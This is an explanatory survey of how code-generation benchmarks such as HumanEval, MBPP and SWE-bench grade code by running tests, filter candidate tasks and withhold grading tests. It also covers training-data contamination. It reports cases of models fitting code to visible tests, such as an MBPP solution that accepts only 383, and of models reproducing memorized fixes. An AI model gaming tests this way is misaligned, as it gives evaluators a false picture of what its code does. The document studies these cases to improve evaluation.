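# Execution-based validation and data-quality filtering in code-generation benchmarks

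## What does it mean to check generated code by running it?

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that measures how well a language model writes code. Each task describes a program in words. The model writes the program, a script runs it against tests with known correct answers, and the score is the share of tasks whose programs pass. This method, called execution-based evaluation, has been the usual way to grade model-written code since about 2021. Developers use the scores to compare models and to inform safety decisions. OpenAI, for example, uses them to judge how far a model can act on its own, which is one of the risks it tracks, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

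### The parts of a task and the grading loop

A task has four parts. The description states what the program should do. The code environment supplies the language version, the libraries and any existing code that the program must fit into. The reference solution is code that the benchmark's makers take as correct. The grading tests determine whether a submission counts as solved, and the model usually does not see them. Records in the benchmark *CodeEval* (2026) also hold the name of the function or class that the model must write. The tests call the code by that name, so a correct function under another name would fail.

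Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, divide a test into an input, an expected output and an assertion, which is a line of code that compares the program's result with the expected one. If a task asks for the median of a list of numbers, a test might use [3, 1, 2] as the input, 2 as the expected output and an assertion that the program's result equals 2. Checking for equality does not always work. When a correct program returns a random number, Wang and colleagues check only that it falls in the right range, and when it would contact a website, they simulate the site's reply.

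Grading then runs like this:

1. The grading script turns the description into a prompt, often with the first line of the function that the model must complete.
2. The model writes its code.
3. The script places the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from damaging the host machine or reaching the network.
4. The script runs the grading tests there, under a time limit.
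5. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. One wrong answer, crash or time-out means failure.

Generated code is run in a sandbox because nobody has read it beforehand. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built theirs because generated programs are often wrong and running untrusted code is a security risk. The time limit also affects scores. With a limit of three seconds and 1,000 attempts per problem, their model solved 25.0% of a set of introductory contest problems. Counting programs that gave no wrong answer but ran too slowly as correct would have raised the figure to 27.8%.

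Step 5 is deliberately harsh. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reported two scores: the average share of tests passed, and "strict accuracy", the share of problems for which the code passed every test. GPT-Neo, an early open model, passed an average of 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. They kept the softer score because early models solved so few problems that strict accuracy could hide progress, and they expected that later work might drop it. The later benchmarks in this section all use the strict rule.

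### What a pass establishes

Suppose that a model answers the median task with this function:

`def median(xs): return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`

The generated median function sorts the list and returns the element at the position given by half the length, rounded down. For [3, 1, 2], the sorted list is [1, 2, 3] and half the length rounds down to 1. Python counts positions from 0, so the function returns 2 and passes the test. For [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3, but the median of an even-length list is the mean of the two middle values, here 2.5. If the benchmark tests only [3, 1, 2], it records the task as solved even though the function gives wrong answers for even-length lists.

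That is a false pass, meaning that the tests accept a wrong or incomplete solution. Real benchmarks contain similar cases. One task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Austin, Odena and colleagues noticed in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) that none of the task's three tests used a string with more than two copies of the character. Every solution from their best model deleted all the copies and still passed. Another task asks whether a number belongs to a sequence called the Woodall numbers, but its tests contained just one member of the sequence, 383. The prompt included the tests, and the model wrote a function that returns true only for 383.

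The opposite error is a false fail, in which the tests reject a correct solution. For example, a median function might always average the two middle positions of the sorted list, which are the same position when the list has odd length. It is right for every list, and on [3, 1, 2] it returns 2.0. A test that compares numbers accepts this, but one that converts the result to text and compares it with "2" rejects it, even though the description never mentioned formatting. Vague descriptions make such mismatches more likely. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, point out that many descriptions don't specify which inputs are legal or how to handle errors, so a capable model may read the task differently from the person who wrote the tests.

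There are three separate claims to make about generated code: that it runs, that it passes the tests, and that it does what the description asked. For the largest model that Austin and colleagues tried, over 63% of failures came from programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, rather than crashing or breaking the rules of the language. The benchmark scores only whether code passes, but people want to know whether it does what was asked. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) defines functional correctness this way, as whether the code captures the intent behind the request. Tests stand in for that intent because a request in ordinary language is ambiguous and incomplete. Code can pass the tests without satisfying the request (a false pass) or satisfy the request but fail the tests (a false fail), so neither claim implies the other.

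### Why execution replaced text comparison

Tests can err in both directions, but benchmarks rely on them mostly because the alternative was much worse. Earlier work usually compared the model's code with the reference solution as text, often with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words two texts share. This works poorly because a programming task has many correct answers. Renaming the variable in a correct median function lowers the overlap without changing the behaviour. Deleting `sorted` from the function above leaves nearly all the text unchanged, but the function then returns 1 for [3, 1, 2] instead of 2.

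Researchers had long graded database queries by running them, and a 2019 project on turning pseudocode into programs graded its output the same way. Then, in 2021, three general benchmarks with tests appeared within four months. APPS, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems collected from coding websites and over 130,000 test cases. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval along with Codex, the model family behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval has 164 Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. The team wrote the tasks by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, which already held solutions to many published problems. MBPP, from Austin and colleagues at Google, has 974 tasks written by crowdworkers, each with a one-function reference solution and three tests.

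In all three papers, BLEU was a poor guide to whether code passed its tests. The strongest evidence comes from APPS. GPT-Neo solved almost three times as many problems as a small version of GPT-2 (1.12% against 0.40%), yet GPT-2 had the higher BLEU score at two of the three difficulty levels. GPT-Neo's BLEU score rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while its success rate fell from 3.9% to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong answers to the same HumanEval task overlapped heavily, and Austin and colleagues attributed BLEU's poor performance partly to renamed variables.

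Newer similarity measures also correlate weakly with whether code passes its tests. Naik tested scores that compare code using a neural network's internal representation of it, which should capture more of the meaning. On the output of ten models, the scores' correlation with passing the tests was 0.16. Their correlation with "editing effort" was 0.72, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the study measured effort as the character-by-character distance from the reference solution.

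Checking code by running it requires someone to write tests, and every run takes time and a sandbox. Chen and colleagues also argued for it on more practical grounds, saying that human developers judge code by tests too and usually merge new code only once it passes them. That is true, but a developer can add a test when something looks wrong, whereas a benchmark's tests stay fixed until someone extends them, as Liu and colleagues later did for HumanEval.

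### Counting attempts: pass@k

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Scores therefore have to be reported with the number of attempts allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes.

The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts per task (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

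pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over all tasks. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. One minus that share is the proportion of groups with at least one success.

If a model makes 10 attempts at the median task and 3 pass, the formula for k = 1 gives 3/10, the plain pass rate. For k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of attempts, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 = 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Using the pass rate to compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)² instead gives 0.51. This method is too low on average because it counts pairs in which the same failure is drawn twice. The formula is unbiased. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, any particular group of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The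 fraction in the formula is an average over such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

The score depends heavily on k. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100. To benefit from the higher rate, a user needs some way to pick out a correct attempt among the hundred. The benchmark uses its grading tests for this, and a user without them will end up with fewer correct answers. With a further-trained version of Codex, 100 attempts per task included a correct answer for 77.5% of tasks, but when the researchers submitted only the attempt that the model rated most probable, 44.5% passed. When every attempt has to work, a more suitable measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass.

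### Tasks inside a repository

HumanEval-style tasks ask for one self-contained function, but most programming work consists of changing existing code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark from that work, using repositories, the shared folders where software projects keep their code and its history. Users report bugs and request features in "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", proposed sets of changes that the maintainers may merge. SWE-bench contains 2,294 such pairs from 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, about 3,000 files on average. It must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The developers' own fix serves as the reference solution, which is called the gold patch in this kind of task.

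The grading tests come from the same pull request. SWE-bench runs each one before and after applying the gold patch. A fail-to-pass test fails before and passes after, so it checks whether a patch fixes the problem. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks whether a patch breaks something that used to work. If a repository contained the faulty median function and a bug report about even-length lists, the test on [1, 2, 3, 4] would be fail-to-pass and the one on [3, 1, 2] would be pass-to-pass. SWE-bench ignores tests that fail after the gold patch.

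A test can also fail before the fix because it cannot run at all, for instance when it calls a function that the fix adds. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents a system for building such tasks automatically, labels these cases "error2pass" and advises against using them because they can make models look weaker than they are.

To grade a submission, the script restores the old code, installs it, adds the new tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the script tries a simple repair, and if that fails too, the score is zero. Otherwise, every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test must pass, and a test missing from the results counts as failed. A task typically has about 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check existing behaviour, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check that the issue is fixed.

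OpenAI equated passing the fail-to-pass tests with doing what was asked when it wrote that if they pass, "this means the edit solves the issue", but the same announcement describes a task where the two differ. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The obvious repair is to make the setting work. The developers had decided to retire it, and their test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording they chose while discussing the pull request. The model sees neither that discussion nor the test, so a patch that makes the setting work is a false fail.

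The way models attempt these tasks has changed far more than the way their work is graded. In 2023 a model read a selection of files and wrote its patch in one go. Now, as Anthropic describes in a guide to evaluating agents, a model uses tools over many rounds, editing files and responding to the results, and unit tests then check the final code. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the criterion that the patch applies and the tests pass. Individual task sets have not stayed useful as long. OpenAI had developers screen SWE-bench by hand and released 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, then advised against using it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), largely because its tasks had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but in a later audit it estimated that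 about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

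## How are candidate tasks filtered before they enter a benchmark?

Benchmark makers who take their tasks from real software discard almost everything they collect. SWE-bench kept about one pull request in 40, and a newer pipeline that builds tasks automatically kept about one in 900. Much of the discarded code is good software, dropped because it came without tests or because nobody could get it to run on another machine.

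Benchmark makers usually start with the checks that take the least work. Some rules need only the text of the code or its history, so they can be applied to millions of candidates. The executability filter comes later because it needs a working environment for each candidate. It keeps a task only if the code builds and runs, and usually only if the reference solution passes the tests.

### Checks that only read the code

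For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 repositories. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited a file with a word such as "test" in its path. These conditions give each task a reference solution, a description and tests for grading. The test rule is crude because an edited test file may have nothing to do with the bug, and only running the tests can show whether it does.

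For *CoderEval*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted every function from the five most popular projects under each of 14 common GitHub tags. They removed test functions, which rarely have tests of their own; interfaces, which declare a function without a body and so leave nothing for a model to write; and deprecated functions, which a project's developers have told people to stop using. Each remaining function became a task only if it ran on the benchmark's platform, passed its project's original tests and had an English comment, which served as the task description.

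People then screened the remaining candidates by hand. They kept functions of more than three lines whose comments reflected what the code did, and which at least one of 13 experienced engineers judged to be common in real work. They also excluded functions with ten or more references to surrounding code, reasoning that no model could write them. This last rule makes the benchmark easier but doesn't remove defects. This left 230 Java tasks from 10 projects, and Yu and colleagues then chose 230 Python tasks from 43 projects to match. Other researchers have since found defects in some of these tasks.

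References to surrounding code matter because a function that calls other parts of its project cannot run alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CODE2BENCH*, filtered for this automatically. They traced every name that a function uses back to its definition. A function was "self-contained" if it needed only itself and the language's built-in features, and "weakly self-contained" if it also used libraries from an approved list, such as NumPy. They discarded everything else. For Python, the counts ran as follows:

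| Stage | Self-contained | Weakly self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in recent commits | about 1.17 million in total | |
| Dependencies within the limits | 27,649 | 12,335 |
| Testable output, moderate complexity | 7,102 | 3,278 |
| Sampling for variety | 901 | 432 |
| Language model rejects trivial tasks | 479 | 315 |
| Tests reach every branch of the code | 217 | 194 |

The testability rule removes functions that return nothing, or the same constant whatever the input, because a test would have nothing useful to compare. The complexity rule is based on the number of independent paths through a function. Straight-line code has one path, and each `if` or loop adds another. Zhang and colleagues kept functions with 2 to 10 paths to exclude trivial tasks and those too complex to test thoroughly.

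The benchmark is small mostly because real functions rarely stand alone. The dependency rule removed about 97% of the functions. The paper names the last stage, which it calls the "Great Filter", as the main reason for the reduction, but that stage removed about half of the 794 functions that reached it. The sampling step, which has nothing to do with quality, removed far more than that.

### Building and running the code

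A build filter removes tasks whose environment has a missing library or the wrong version of one, because every submission would fail regardless of what the model wrote. Running the tests then identifies tasks where they all pass on the old code, which would let a model get credit without changing anything. To prevent this, SWE-bench requires each task to have at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that fails on the old code and passes after the reference fix.

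Jimenez and colleagues set up the environments by hand, one for each release version of each project. A separate environment for every task would have been more reliable but too much work, and a single one for the whole project usually didn't suit its older versions. They discarded a candidate if any step of installing, patching or testing failed, which generally removed about half of the candidates. They also dropped tasks whose tests, before the fix, raised Python's errors for a missing module or attribute. In these "error2pass" cases, a model would often have to guess the name that the tests call.

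The filters kept 2,294 of the 11,407 candidates. The share kept varied widely between projects. It was 44 of 84 for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, but only 57 of 787 for Pylint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. The web framework Django supplied 37% of the final tasks.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request edited. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the approach to seven languages, runs a project's full test suite three times: on the old code, after adding the new tests, and after adding both the tests and the fix. It discards the task if any test passes before the fix and fails after it. This removes tasks whose reference solution breaks something else in the project, provided the project has a test for it.

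Setting up environments by hand limits a benchmark to a few projects, so newer pipelines give the job to a language model. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, used an agent that inspects a repository, tries to install it, reads the error messages and revises its script until the test suite runs. Their pipeline covers 20 programming languages:

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
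|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Change includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository filters, such as popularity | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue text clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The agent cost about nine cents per repository. Building an environment for each of the 583,809 candidates took more resources, using about 26,400 hours of machine time. Only 7% of the candidates ran and had a fail-to-pass test.

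Many of the rest probably had nothing wrong with them. With one attempt per repository, the agent succeeded on only about 20%. It could pick an incompatible version of the language, miss a system library, or stop too early with a setup that looked complete. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried the agent on 103 tasks from existing benchmarks, for which people had already written working setups. Its best configuration reproduced the correct set of fail-to-pass tests for 27% of the tasks in one attempt. With ten attempts, at least one was right for 63%. The pipeline may also lose valid tasks because it works out a setup for a recent version of each project and reuses it for all of that project's older tasks, a shortcut that Jimenez and colleagues had rejected.

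An environment that works today can break later if the tests download something while they run. To avoid this, the pipeline in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) gives its agent network access only during the build and runs the tests offline, so the agent has to install everything they need in advance. The pipeline also replaces the repository with a fresh copy before testing, so that a task cannot depend on files the build left there.

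A task can pass these checks even if its description isn't good enough to work from. Badertdinov and colleagues had three language models read each issue and kept a task only if all three found it clear, which removed a fifth of the tasks. The filter is probably weak, because when they tested their instructions with a single model, it flagged only 10% of the issues that people had rated as underspecified. Using three models should catch more, but many vague tasks are likely to remain.

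### Letting a language model write the tests

About 70% of the pull requests that Badertdinov and colleagues collected had no tests, so pipelines like theirs cannot use them. In *CODEBENCHGEN*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the tests instead. They built the Exec-CSN benchmark from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions. They sampled 5,000 functions and removed those whose source file was no longer available and those that read or wrote data outside the program, which left 4,079. GPT-4 then turned each remaining function into a script that could run alone, with stand-ins for missing files and online services, and wrote at least three test cases for it.

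At that point, 1,260 of the reference solutions passed their own tests. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the error messages from the failures and let it debug them for up to three rounds, which raised the count to 1,973, then 2,155, then 2,343. Finally, they ran everything again in one shared environment, where different tasks' libraries could conflict, and removed potentially destructive code. That left 1,931 tasks, or 47% of the 4,079.

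The debugging loop saved many usable functions from being discarded, but GPT-4 could edit the reference solution and the surrounding code as well as the tests. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the code and tests agree, and both could differ from what the original programmer intended. The edits seem to have been modest. Variable names in the original and adapted functions overlapped by 83% on average, and computer science graduate students solved 81.3% of a sample of 64 tasks.

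A year later, the same team tightened the design in *REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which still copies each function into a separate script for testing but gives the model under evaluation the original repository. For the evaluation set, the copied function had to have the same syntax tree as the original, meaning the same code apart from details such as spacing, and the tests had to reach every branch. Of 1,043 functions, 296 (28%) passed. The training set required only 80% coverage, and a language model could approve functions whose code had changed. Of 17,448 functions, 7,415 (42%) passed.

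The tests in RepoST run a submission and the original function on the same inputs and compare the results. The model that writes the tests therefore doesn't have to predict the correct results, which it might get wrong. But if the original function has a bug, its incorrect results count as correct.

A test can also run every line of a function without checking the result, so Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the tests were correct and complete. They then had graduate students judge 20 of the same examples. The students approved 9 of the 10 that GPT-4o had approved and 4 of the 10 that it had rejected. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but it suggests that GPT-4o is more often too strict than too lenient.

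### Repeated runs, coverage and duplicates

Some tests are flaky, meaning they can give different results on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing. A reference solution may therefore pass once by chance, and a correct submission may fail by chance. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and dropped those whose results changed, which removed about 3%. Three runs mostly catch the flakiest tests, since a test that fails at random once in 20 runs will still give the same result three times in a row about 86% of the time.

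*SWT-Bench* (2024) started with SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks and excluded 311 whose gold patch either could not run without errors or did not reliably pass the tests, leaving 1,983. All 311 had passed SWE-bench's own, weaker validation.

Coverage filters catch tests that don't run every part of the solution. Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches, such as the two outcomes of an `if`, that the tests reach. If the reference solution for the median task uses an `if` to treat even-length lists separately, a test on [3, 1, 2] reaches only one of the two branches. Requiring 100% branch coverage would force the benchmark's makers to add a test with an even-length list, which the faulty median function would fail.

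But the measure depends on how the reference solution is written. A reference that always averages the two middle positions has no branches, so the single test on [3, 1, 2] gives full coverage and the faulty function still passes. The measure also does not count branches that exist only in the model's code. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by generating about 500 varied inputs per task, including edge cases such as empty lists. For CoderEval, the lead author wrote extra tests by hand, aiming for full branch coverage.

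Coverage can expose faults in reference solutions too. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an MBPP solution that calls an undefined function, `swap`. Python raises the error only when it reaches that call, which happens only if the first of two numbers is larger than the second. The broken solution would pass a set of tests that never includes such a pair.

Cao and colleagues also found two MBPP tasks that both ask for a function to sort a list. Duplicates like these give one skill extra weight in the score and make the benchmark look larger than it is. The problem grows when benchmark makers generate tasks from templates. To build *PerfCodeBench*, which tests whether models can speed up code, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) created many variants of the same task by changing details such as input size, then capped the number from each family. They also removed tasks with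 unstable timings and tasks where the supposedly optimised reference was no faster than the original code. These filters, together with checks that everything compiled and ran, cut more than 8,000 tasks to 1,854.

### How common are these checks?

The pipelines above are more careful than most. Cao and colleagues checked 672 code benchmarks published between 2014 and 2025 against HOW2BENCH, their 55-point good-practice checklist. They report that 46% did not check the quality of their data and 67.1% did not remove duplicates. Only 1.2% ran code as a quality check, and 85% did not ensure "reliable judgement".

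These figures describe what benchmark papers mention. Two annotators read each paper and used keywords to look for evidence of each practice. To identify benchmarks whose makers ran code to validate their data, they looked for words such as "execute", "compile" and "unit tests" in the description of the validation. If a paper didn't mention a practice, they counted it as absent. The annotators agreed well with each other, but they would have counted duplicate removal as absent even if a team had done it without reporting it.

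The 1.2% figure, about eight of the 672 benchmarks, is almost certainly too low as an estimate of how many run their code. The survey's list includes SWE-bench, CoderEval, Multi-SWE-bench, SWT-Bench and SWE-Factory, which all ran reference solutions against tests and would alone make up five of those eight. One likely explanation is that each benchmark received a single label. The shares for no check (46.0%), manual checks (45.8%), running code (1.2%) and other methods (6.4%) add up to 99.4%, so a benchmark that used both people and execution may appear only under manual checks. Many of the 672 also have no tests to run, because they cover work such as summarising code. Only 257 use passing tests as their standard of correctness.

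The paper's appendix defines the 85% figure more narrowly than its label suggests, as the share of benchmarks with test-based grading that did not consider how much of the code their tests cover. The main text gives 82.5% for what seems to be the same measure. The total number of benchmarks behind the percentage is also uncertain, because the yearly counts for 2023 to 2025 alone add up to 224, or 87% of 257. Under either percentage, more than four in five of the benchmarks did not consider coverage.

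The paper is also inconsistent about its total. It usually gives 672 benchmarks, but it introduces the data-quality results as covering 572. At least one percentage uses the smaller number, since the 409 benchmarks that include Python make up 71.5% of 572 but only 61% of 672. The quality-check figures fit 672 better, because Cao and colleagues count 277 benchmarks with manual checks in 2024 and 2025 alone, which is more than 45.8% of 572. If the total is 672, about 309 benchmarks reported no quality check of any kind.

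## Why is test code removed, and does removal keep the answers hidden?

"Test-code removal" refers to two practices. Benchmark makers leave test functions out of the pool of code that models must write, so the tasks resemble ordinary product code. They also withhold the grading tests until after the model submits its answer, so the model can't write code that handles only the cases in those tests. Neither practice hides an answer that a model learned in training, and SWE-bench's answers have been on the public internet for years.

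### Leaving test functions out of the task pool

*CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this rule. Its dataset, CodeSearchNet, has about six million functions, about two million of them paired with their documentation, and later supplied the functions for Exec-CSN. Husain, Wu and colleagues built it to improve code search, where a programmer types a request in ordinary language and gets back matching functions. They removed documented functions that had "test" in their names or were shorter than three lines, along with standard methods such as Java's `toString`.

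Their stated reason was to make the data a more realistic stand-in for code search. They didn't justify the test rule separately, but someone searching for code to sort a list presumably wants the sorting function, not `test_sort`. Yu and colleagues also left test functions out of CoderEval.

Matching on names is crude. The rule removes `shortest_path` and `latest_version` because both contain "test", but it keeps a helper called `assert_valid` even if only tests use it. These errors matter little in a collection of two million functions. Similar filters are still in use. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) drops generic function names such as "get", "test" and "main", though the purpose there is to keep only names that describe what the function does.

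A benchmark that excludes test functions as tasks doesn't measure how well a model writes tests, which is a large part of a developer's job. SWT-Bench covers that skill separately by having models write tests that reproduce a reported bug. The exclusion also doesn't hide existing tests from the model. If the task is to write `sort_items` inside a real project, `test_sort_items` may be in the next folder.

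### Withholding the grading tests

A pull request usually contains both the fix and its tests, so SWE-bench separated them by file path, using the same kind of rule that had selected the pull requests. Changes to files with a test-related path went into a test patch, and all other changes went into the gold patch. SWE-bench then applied both patches and checked that the test results matched those of the original pull request.

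The path rule can misclassify source code as test code. Django, for example, ships testing tools for its users in `django/test`, and a fix to those tools would probably end up in the test patch. Running the tests should catch most such cases, because the tests would already pass before the script applied the gold patch, leaving the task without a fail-to-pass test.

Discussion of a bug can also reveal the fix, so Jimenez and colleagues included only comments written before the pull request's first commit. Any solution suggested before that commit stays in the description.

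The model receives the old code with the project's existing tests, which an agent can run. Only the new and changed tests are missing. But *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system doesn't know which existing tests should still pass after the fix.

Withholding the new tests is realistic, since most bug reports come without tests. It also stops the model from fitting its code to them. In the MBPP task whose prompt included the tests, for example, the solution recognised only the number 383. Ahmed and colleagues looked for the same problem in repository tasks. They had models write a test from each of 449 bug reports, then revise the code or the test until the code passed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the visible test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. In one Django task, the visible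 test checked how a single simple value was displayed. The revised patch displayed that value correctly but failed the hidden test, which also covered lists, nested values and a value that can't be converted to valid JSON, a common data format.

Some of those 14 failures have causes other than fitting code to the visible test. Revision ran only where the first attempt had failed the visible test, so these tasks were probably harder. Some of the model-written tests may also have been wrong. Even among patches that passed the visible test without revision, 22% failed the hidden tests.

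The grading tests are hidden from the model only during the task. Jimenez and colleagues published all the tasks, with their gold patches and tests, in a single file that anyone can download. The fixes were already public on GitHub.

### When the model already knows the fix

A model that has memorized the gold patch can pass the tests without seeing them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to benefit from having seen later versions of the code. This evidence is weak because the best model in the comparison solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, even when told which files to edit, so any effect of memorization would have been hard to detect.

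By February 2026, OpenAI had found that removing the tests doesn't always keep the answers hidden. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django. That information could have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, and withholding the tests doesn't prevent that.

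OpenAI then built an automated probe for contamination, meaning exposure to the tasks or solutions during training. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned three models, chosen to exclude reasoning models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it adapted its approach to what had worked so far. It could change its instructions and questions, and supply the opening words of the other model's reply.

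After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 held the answers, it could have given them away in its questions, so a second judge checked the strong cases for that. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that it published:

| Model | Task | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
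|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | Django queries the database when a login has no username | Task ID and part of the description | The condition that the fix added, with its file and method |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Astropy, an astronomy library, converts some arrays automatically | Task ID and the topic | The file, the method, and the comment and code that the fix deleted |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Django accepts usernames that end in a line break | Task ID only | Details of the description, the new username pattern and the line numbers of the change |

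The Gemini example is the most convincing because the question contained no hint of the answer. The Claude example is weaker because the lines Claude reproduced were in Astropy's public code before the fix, where anyone attempting the task can read them.

GPT-5.2's patch nearly matched the gold patch, although OpenAI says it was exact. The model clearly reproduced the right two lines from memory, but it put them too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under another name. This introduces a bug: if a site's own code passes the login name as `email` instead of `username`, the patched function would reject the login even with the right password.

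OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training, but did not say how many. Using the same probe, it found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report leakage rates for SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model a task's ID and revealed its description piece by piece, without access to the code, while human experts checked the model's output for details it hadn't been given. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and reproduced specifics of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often do from the description.

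To see how much familiarity raises scores, they disguised the repositories by renaming files, classes and functions, and by reordering and rewriting some of the code without changing what it did. Three models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but they ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder, so they also tried one model on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved about 19 with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not make the tasks harder, but it is not decisive, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

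Rewording the description alone lowered scores by at most two points, while renaming things in the code lowered them by six or more, which suggests that rewording is a weak defence. Yu and colleagues relied on rewording in CoderEval, where engineers wrote new descriptions because models had probably seen the originals.

Models don't often submit a remembered fix word for word. The maintainers of SWE-bench compared submitted patches with the gold patches, ignoring comments and extra files. Submissions to SWE-bench Verified matched the gold patch exactly on an average of 6.7% of tasks, and the highest rate was 13%, excluding one faulty upload. Some of those matches will be coincidence, since a one-line fix may have only one natural form. But the check would miss a model that remembered an unstated parameter name and wrote the rest itself, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with `edit_only`.

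Some task environments also still contained later project history that included the solution, and benchmark makers now remove it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) deletes the later commits, and *SWE-Time* (2026) supplies the code for some of its tasks with no history.

Removing what a model has already learned is much harder. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers put their data behind a password and that developers filter their training data for "canary strings", unique markers that identify a benchmark's files. Both measures work only for future models, and neither hides a fix that is public in the project itself, which is why OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately.

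### What solvers lose without the tests

Developers normally work with tests in view, so they can see exactly what the code should do and run the tests to check whether they are done. A model without the grading tests has only the description, which is a serious handicap when the tests require something the description leaves out. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports that leading systems solve 31% of such tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

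When Ahmed and colleagues let a system using Claude 3.7 Sonnet see the real tests, the number of tasks it solved rose only from 229 to 243 out of 449. Some patches that passed the revealed tests still broke existing behaviour, 13 of 223 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of 194 with GPT-4o. Both models are old by now, and a stronger one would probably make more use of the tests. If a system already solves 88% of the well-specified tasks, most of its remaining gains depend on details that only the tests contain.

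*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found a much larger effect with newer models. Its benchmark has a single task, which is to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programs can reuse. The benchmark can withhold its tests or let the solver run them. A working version of the original table served as the specification, so there was no vague description to misread. Two coding agents, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, made nine attempts each. In six of its nine attempts, each agent could run the 222 grading tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

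Without access to the tests, the agents passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, they passed 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 attempts. In the remaining attempt, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. The feedback was useful because it exposed real missing behaviour that the agents' own tests hadn't revealed.

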